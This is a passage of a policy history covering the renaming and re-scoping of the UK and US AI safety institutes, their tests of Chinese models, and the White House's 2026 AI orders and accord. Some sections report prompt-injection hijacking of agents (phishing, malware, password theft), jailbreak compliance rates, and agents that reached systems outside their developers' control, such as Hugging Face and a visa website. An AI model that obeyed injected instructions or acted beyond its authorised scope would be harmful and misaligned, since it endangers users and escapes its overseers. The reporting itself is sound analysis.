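According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he also cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology, a risk that should have worried a minister who wanted people to adopt it faster. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the biggest internet platforms would decide what data to train AI on without public debate.

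The Ada Lovelace Institute had a stake in the matter because the founding paper had named it among the organisations whose work the tests of societal impacts would build on.

Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias in AI now, and had received no reply when he published. The nearest thing to an answer is a letter that Kyle (2025) sent on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He did not mention the Ada Lovelace Institute, but he gave four reasons for the change:

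1. The new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks to security.
2. AI's abilities in the areas most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.
3. The change matched what the public expected of such a body.
4. Kyle's department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech in other ways.

For the fourth reason, Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and his department's work on AI assurance, the methods of checking that a system is fit to use. This partly answers Birtwistle, because the loan software and policing tools that worried campaigners had always been at the edge of the institute's remit. A scheme that supports practical remedies may suit those tools better than a laboratory for advanced models.

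But neither programme replaces the institute's access to new models before their release. Kyle's letter names nobody responsible for checking whether a chatbot used by millions of people gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

Kyle and Birtwistle both claimed public support without citing a survey. They may both be right, since people can expect a security institute to study weapons and also want somebody to check for discrimination. They also cited Bengio's report, Kyle for its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and Birtwistle for its findings on bias. The report covers both subjects, as Harris had wanted AI safety to do, but Kyle's institute would now concentrate on the first.

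### Howard Lutnick's statement

The US institute kept the word "safety" for almost four months longer than the UK institute. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that would have retained the word, citing two people familiar with the matter. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. The institute had already narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body.

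Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Axios' sources were right, somebody removed "safety" from the name late, apparently after officials had written most of the center's duties. The final name is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted the center to do.

The US announcement was much more hostile to past policy than Kyle's had been. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples of such censorship or regulation. The institute had never regulated anyone or told a company what its models could say. A different part of the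 Commerce Department had run the reporting scheme under Biden's revoked order.

Lutnick also said that the centre would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvão (2025), a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick promised in the same statement to free companies from standards and to hold them to standards. The two promises are compatible if the old standards were the ones he considered censorship, but he did not say which standards he meant.

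The department gave the centre six main tasks:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security
- assess the abilities of American and rival countries' AI, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition
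- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system or get into it)
- coordinate tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure US dominance of international standards

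The second task came with an instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's department did not define "demonstrable". It probably means that testers can show a model has a dangerous ability, for instance by having it find and exploit software flaws. It cannot mean that the harm has already happened, because nobody had used AI to cause a mass-casualty biological attack.

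On that reading, the word alone does not explain what the department left out. Testers can also demonstrate discrimination, as the British institute did with career advice, and some behaviour relevant to loss of control, as Apollo Research did with its simulated trader. The department left out discrimination because the task covered only risks to national security. The words "such as" allowed tests of loss of control, but officials did not instruct anyone to run them.

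### What the US list kept

Much of the list came from Biden's administration. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, one of the documents he had called for in Executive Order 14110. It instructed the Commerce Department to serve as the "primary United States Government point of contact" for private AI developers and to arrange "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). Lutnick's department used nearly the same words to make CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, but it left out "safety" and did not repeat that the tests should take place before release.

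According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Biden's memorandum had asked for tests on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the autonomy of AI systems. Lutnick's department also named the first three as examples of risks.

Lutnick's list omitted several of the institute's original tasks from 2023 and early 2024. Akin Gump reported at the institute's launch that its work included reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. The institute's strategic vision also covered individual rights. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* adds that the institute was to let researchers "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

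The emphasis on rival countries and foreign regulation was new. Under Biden, the institute had worked with other countries on a common understanding of AI risks. Its successor still had to work internationally, but partly to oppose other governments' rules. A body that tests models and also argues against regulating them may find it awkward to publish a result that supports regulation.

### The remits side by side

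The table compares the official descriptions of each institute before and after it was renamed. "Dropped" means officials expressly excluded the risk as a focus, and "unmentioned" means they left it out without comment. The column for the US institute before 2025 combines the tasks announced at its launch with those in Biden's 2024 memorandum, as Akin Gump, MeriTalk and Lawfare summarized them.

| Risk | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, 2023 to 2024 | US, June 2025 |
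|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Dropped | Named | Unmentioned |
| Misinformation | Named, as disinformation campaigns | Unmentioned, but freedom of speech excluded | Unmentioned, but authentication of AI content named | Unmentioned, but foreign influence through rivals' AI named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
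| Loss of control | Named | Named, in Kyle's speech and letter | Named, as autonomy | Unmentioned |
| Foreign models | Unmentioned | Named | Unmentioned | Named |

Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons are the only risks named in every column. Both governments also added the evaluation of foreign models, for somewhat different reasons. Kyle wanted the same scrutiny for every model, whereas Lutnick's department wanted to find flaws and covert behaviour in rivals' systems and learn how the United States compared with its competitors.

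The UK and US governments diverged on loss of control. Kyle presented it as one of the main reasons for having an institute, so his department's new list of duties still covered catastrophic risk broadly. Lutnick did not mention it, although the White House called for research on controlling AI in its Action Plan seven weeks later.

### The International Network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members, including the United States, were the same as at the Network's first meeting.

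Officials explained that the Network's priorities were evolving and that the science of testing had to keep pace with AI. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British announcement uses "safety" only in the Network's old name. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, talked about trust instead, and officials presented public trust as a way to get more people to use AI.

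The new name describes the members' work fairly well, since they compared testing methods in their first joint exercise. The old name had also become inaccurate, because the British and American members no longer called themselves safety institutes. But "measurement" doesn't specify what the members should measure, while "safety" at least committed them to looking for possible harm.

In May 2026 NIST similarly renamed the US institute's consortium, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST says the consortium will concentrate on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. It also restarted a task group on chemical and biological security. Another group, whose name includes "Bias Effects", will work with a research agency for the intelligence services on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models.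 So misinformation returned to the consortium's work as a problem for intelligence analysts who use these models, whereas Harris had been worried about voters.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The word "safety" disappeared from the summits' names before it disappeared from the institutes' names. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, but the next one, in May 2024, was the AI Seoul Summit. Biden and Sunak were still in office, and safety remained a central subject. Gina Raimondo released the US institute's strategic vision that week, and the announcement included the argument that "safety fosters innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

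France then held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, Vance used the change of title to introduce his own subject. He had not come "to talk about AI safety", he said, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (quoted in Meyer).

The summits' titles are weak evidence of what governments discussed. A host chooses a title to suit its own aims, and a broader one can cover jobs, public services and poorer countries' access to AI as well as industry's interests. The statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris included promises on access and inclusion, which were closer to the concerns of the ethics side than most of the Bletchley agenda had been. Although "safety" disappeared from the summit's title, some of the subjects Harris had included under that word stayed on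 the programme.

### A change of priorities or of label

Observers disagreed about whether more than the institutes' names had changed. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes a "sharp turn" by Britain away from AI safety and towards the new American priorities. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more hopeful. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement reported in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

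The same division appeared in the United States. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the government's priorities had shifted from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards speed and global competition. They saw the influence of companies in this shift. In March, OpenAI had proposed turning the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, and CAISI's role as industry's main contact looks similar. But Biden had given the Commerce Department that role five months before OpenAI's proposal, so the similarity is poor evidence that the company shaped the new centre.

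In an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan, about 94% of the responses from civil society emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of those from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer restrictions. This shows that organised civil society had different priorities from those in Lutnick's statement. The comments are a poor guide to public opinion, because people who comment usually have strong views or an interest in the result.

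FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the name signalled a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but that the body's main role appeared "more or less the same". Carson went further and welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He also wanted Congress to give the centre enough money and authority, which is easier to ask for if both parties think they are supporting the same institution.

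This disagreement depends largely on whether CAISI is compared with the US institute's actual testing or with its announced tasks. Little changed in the testing, because the institute's 2024 tests of Claude and o1 had not measured discrimination either. But the institute lost all of its announced tasks concerned with rights. That loss matters even though it had done little of that work, because an official remit affects whom a body hires, what its staff can propose and what outsiders can ask of it. Campaigners had relied on the broad remit in March 2024, when they urged the institute not to neglect present harms. After June 2025 they could no longer point to it.

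Axios suggested that a more practical test would be how much money the administration put into NIST. Trump had proposed cuts across the federal government, including at NIST, though MacKenzie noted that Trump's outline budget would maintain funding for AI research.

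## What the two institutes did after the renaming

In July 2026, thirteen months after Lutnick renamed the US institute, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of a Chinese model. The two had tested Claude and o1 together in late 2024, so their cooperation outlasted both name changes and a change of US president. The new test concerned cyberattacks, one of the few risks that both governments had kept on their lists. At the time, the US institute was losing its second director in four months and had about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

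### A joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone could download the model and run it where the company could not monitor its use. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave other governments and companies a few days' warning before the planned release of the weights.

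The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. At the last and most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

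For the second test, the institutes had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

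The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They also said their test network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. The result therefore falls well short of the huge cyberattacks that Harris warned about in London.

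The gap in ability between Kimi K3 and the US models is also a poor measure of the gap in danger. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure everything they could do, but the public does not get those versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A weaker model that anyone can download and that rarely refuses might help more criminals than a stronger one whose developer blocks such requests.

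### The British institute and the science of testing

The UK institute also coordinates the renamed International Network, whose members met in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance document, which is for independent organisations that test AI and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping good records.

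None of these subjects is a kind of harm. The guidance would make results more reliable whether an organisation was testing for weapons knowledge or repeating the British study of biased career advice, but it gives no reason to repeat that study.

Three members published essays alongside it, each relevant to problems other than weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute discussed testing the whole system people use, not only the model inside it. Such testing would suit many of the present harms that campaigners worried about in 2023. For example, testing only the software that predicted nursing-home stays would have missed how insurers used the predictions. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first what decision a result would change. Canada's argued that testers should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about chemical weapons.

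Neither the Kimi K3 test nor the Network's guidance deals with discrimination, which Kyle had ruled out as a focus. His decision still allowed the institute to study other questions about society, such as whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs.

### The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre published at least five evaluations of named models between September 2025 and July 2026. All five were of Chinese models, with American models as the comparison.

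| Published | Model | Developer | What the centre found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| By June 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind leading US models |
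| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks |

The figure of eight months comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The centre had two obvious reasons to evaluate Chinese models. The White House had told it to evaluate the leading ones in its Action Plan, and their developers publish the weights, so the centre could test them without the permission it needed for unreleased American models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers.

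The first and widest of these studies, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reports two large differences in security. The first concerned the hijacking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those built on leading US models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

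The second difference concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. This matters to a company that builds a customer service tool on DeepSeek, but less for stopping a determined criminal. As the centre's staff later pointed out in their report on GLM-5.2, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

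Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmarks support a clear American lead in 2025, though not in everything. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. Because the Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, readers abroad had reason to check such comparisons. The centre let them do so for GLM-5.2 by publishing its benchmarks and settings. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to make sure it was running the model properly.

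Of these studies, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also came closest to addressing bioweapons. Staff put sensitive biological questions to several models and recorded whether each answered, and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and more fully than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The testers did not score whether the answers were correct, so the study measured how readily the model answered, not how much its answers would help. On cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without giving a reason.

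### A test for political slant

The DeepSeek study included a test of political content, in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The centre repeated the exercise with Kimi K2 Thinking and published more detail. Staff asked five models, one of them American, a set of questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They calculated the average percentage of the party's talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in the other two languages. Staff had added questions since the DeepSeek study, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

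This was an unusually simple test for ideological bias. The centre looked only for claims it associated with one foreign government, so it didn't need a standard of political neutrality. Its method therefore doesn't help an official decide whether an American model is "woke".

The test also returned to misinformation and bias, two subjects that the administration had been removing from NIST's documents. Ten weeks after the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, NIST's centre published a measurement of misleading political claims. The language results were close to what NIST had earlier called bias. Its 2024 list of risks had counted worse performance in some languages as a form of harmful bias, and Kimi K2 Thinking gave more of the party's view when asked in Chinese than in English. The centre described this unequal treatment of users as censorship.

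The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards but has no section on political content, so the slant test had not become a regular part of the centre's work.

### Agreements with developers

The centre kept the relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic that it had formed under Biden. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models for security tests before releasing them to the public. By the following Monday the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters could not establish why, and neither the department nor the White House had explained whether the agreements still stood.

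NIST's website also lists less prominent agreements that the centre made. One is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Another is with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help it evaluate AI systems before purchase. The site also lists guidance on the statistics of model tests and on monitoring AI systems after release. Such monitoring could catch biased decisions as well as security faults, so it was one of the few parts of the centre's work that still related to the earlier, wider idea of safety.

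### Money and directors

Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts this at about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so the smaller institute had far more to test in its own country.

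The centre also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge in April 2026 and left within a week. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he still held both jobs in November. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason for Fall's departure. It adds that the White House did not name the centre as a participant in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although it did name the Commerce Department.

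### What officials confirmed and what unnamed sources said

Much of the 2026 news about the centre came from anonymous sources. The table separates their accounts from information that officials confirmed or that anyone could check.

| Event | Confirmed or visible | According to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's departure, April | He left within days | The White House asked him to resign because he had worked for Anthropic |
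| Testing agreements, May | The department published the announcement and it disappeared within a week | White House officials ordered its removal until Trump had finished an executive order |
| Fall's departure, July | The Commerce Department confirmed it | None |
| Halt in publication | Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped | Administration officials told the centre in June to stop |
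| Control by the White House, autumn | The White House did not answer AP's specific questions | Staff had to report informally to a White House office |

The explanation for Burns's removal comes from the Washington Post, as reported in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. It is plausible because the administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time and some officials gave the Wall Street Journal a similar account.

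It is less clear when the centre stopped publishing its assessments. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of the Journal's article, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre in June to stop publishing them while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. The centre kept testing models internally. But it published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later, and updated the second on 12 August. Either the instruction had exceptions for Chinese models or officials relaxed it for a few weeks. AP reported in November that publication had stopped, and late that month the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the GLM-5.2 study under its news.

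Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. The Canadian essay for the International Network recommends withholding such details but publishing a test's purpose and method. The centre's reports on Chinese models had published both without giving away an attack, so officials did not need to stop publishing altogether to protect the dangerous details.

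Two separate reports describe closer control by the White House. On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters summary of an article in The Information, which said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. AP's two sources, both former officials, described an informal request to report to a White House office. The accounts differ on the details, but they agree on the general claim and come from people with different jobs, which makes it fairly credible.

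Some of the people AP interviewed feared that the change would lead officials to soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre money and influence. The objection most relevant to the full-spectrum framing came from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who argued that by treating model safety as a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy, the administration was overshadowing the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The centre had dropped privacy and civil rights from its tasks in 2025, before the White House took a closer interest, so the new arrangement can't have caused that loss, but it would make it harder to reverse.

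### The House bill

The centre could change so quickly because no law described it.

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the centre into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

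Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, which would have put the centre's funding slightly above that of its British counterpart. He withdrew that proposal and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the argument to endanger the bill. OpenAI had also asked for a stronger centre with more resources.

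The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. In late November the centre was using the administration's name rather than the bill's, which suggests that the bill had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the new session opens in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would combine a permanent centre with safety provisions for the most advanced models and a federal override of many state AI laws. States had written most of the recent rules on automated insurance denials, so the draft could make the testing of dangerous models permanent while weakening protection against some present harms.

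### What survived of each remit

The British institute kept most of its 2023 remit but dropped its planned tests for discrimination. It still tested whether models could help attackers and whether the models' safeguards held, and it helped other countries test models in comparable ways. It also had a budget that the US centre lacked.

The US centre kept the cyber tests and added some work on biological safeguards, mostly on models that Chinese companies had already released. None of its published evaluations measured whether an AI system treats Americans unequally, and it had not published such a test under Biden either. In 2024 it did publish the results of its tests on unreleased American models, but by November 2026 the public could no longer see whether it was still finding anything dangerous in such models.

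## The return of catastrophic risk to US policy in 2026

While the US institute was losing directors and publishing less, the White House began to address the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme for testing the most capable models before release. In the autumn he signed an accord with six AI companies and set up a task force. These documents cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that act in ways their makers did not intend. They leave out discrimination, the other half of the 2023 framing.

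Officials reacted first to models that had become good at hacking. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the cybersecurity risks of frontier models as the apparent reason for the June order. Then, over the summer, AI agents reached systems outside their developers' control. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a range of institutions worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). NIST had left loss of control off its 2024 list of twelve risks because the list included only risks with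 existing evidence. By autumn 2026 there was some evidence, although the harm was far from catastrophic.

### The order on testing frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design a testing scheme with other agencies. It was to work as follows:

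1. The agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
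4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft of the executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The cut to 30 days may matter less than it appears to, because that period comes before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

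The scheme makes sense for cyberattacks in particular. A model that can find software flaws is as useful to the people who repair software as to those who attack it, so giving defenders a head start reduces the danger. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A head start would help less against bioweapons, because hospitals cannot protect patients from a new pathogen in 30 days. The order does not mention biological weapons, and its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities.

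Biden's order required developers to report their models and test results to the Commerce Department but gave the government no access to the models. Trump's order invites developers to hand over their models but requires nothing of them, and it rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer that expects an unfavourable finding can therefore choose not to hand over its model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the US institute access to their models since 2024 without being required to, so a voluntary scheme can get some results.

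The administration saw no conflict with its earlier policy. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and the order against ideological bias among Trump's achievements.

### "Super Intelligence" as the official word for AI

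On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full. He told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. He added that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Existing regulations, contracts and presidential orders could keep their wording.

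Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean something else. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines more intelligent than itself. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term. According to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?*, Bostrom meant an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains". Many safety researchers worry about existential risk because they think people might not be able to control such a system.

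The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in a federal statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, summarises this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The term would therefore cover the software that estimated how many days Medicare Advantage patients would need in a nursing home, as well as a program that screens tenants.

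Trump justified the change in the order's first section by writing that today's frontier systems can do far more than people envisioned when the field got its name 70 years ago. That is true of the best models, but the definition covers all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objects that even the best are "nowhere near" the superintelligence that experts describe. People can reasonably dispute how near they are, but even if the latest chatbot were superintelligent, the order would still mislabel tenant-screening software.

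The change could also make the dangers of superintelligence harder to discuss in government, because officials would have to call every AI system Super Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The order would not extend their ban to software such as tenant-screening tools, because a law can define its own terms. But officials would have no separate term for what the bill would prohibit.

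Harris had similarly used "existential" in London, applying a word from safety research to a lost health plan so that people would take the loss more seriously. Trump applied another of the field's words to ordinary software to make AI more appealing, after a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on it. He had complained at the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. A few days before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described its aim as rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

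Academics were mostly unimpressed by the name. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing" that suited AI companies, and Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, thought it exaggerated what AI can do now. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

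The order has very little immediate effect, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. It does not amend any statute or require private companies to do anything. Trump has talked as if it did. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone still using the old term to be "THE ENEMY", and in late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission would probably need to go through formal rulemaking first, and companies might sue on the grounds that the rule compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

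Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. No proposal had become public by late November, and the order does not require the White House to publish one. Only Congress could enact a new definition. This part of the order could matter most, because a narrower definition might exempt simpler software from the laws that now apply to "artificial intelligence".

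### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

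- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that stop the models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether they work
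- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports

Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. With that word and the clause on hacking, the signatories addressed loss of control, which Harris had not mentioned in London and Lutnick had left off the US institute's list of tasks in 2025. They did not mention extinction, though one of them, Anthropic, had listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share sale prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware.

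The accord resembles the commitments that Biden's officials obtained from AI companies in 2023, which were also voluntary. It omits the 2023 promises on watermarks, bias and effects on society, but its outside audit of a company's controls and its board committee are more specific than most of the 2023 commitments. The leaders of fewer companies signed this time. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies were among the first seven to make the 2023 commitments.

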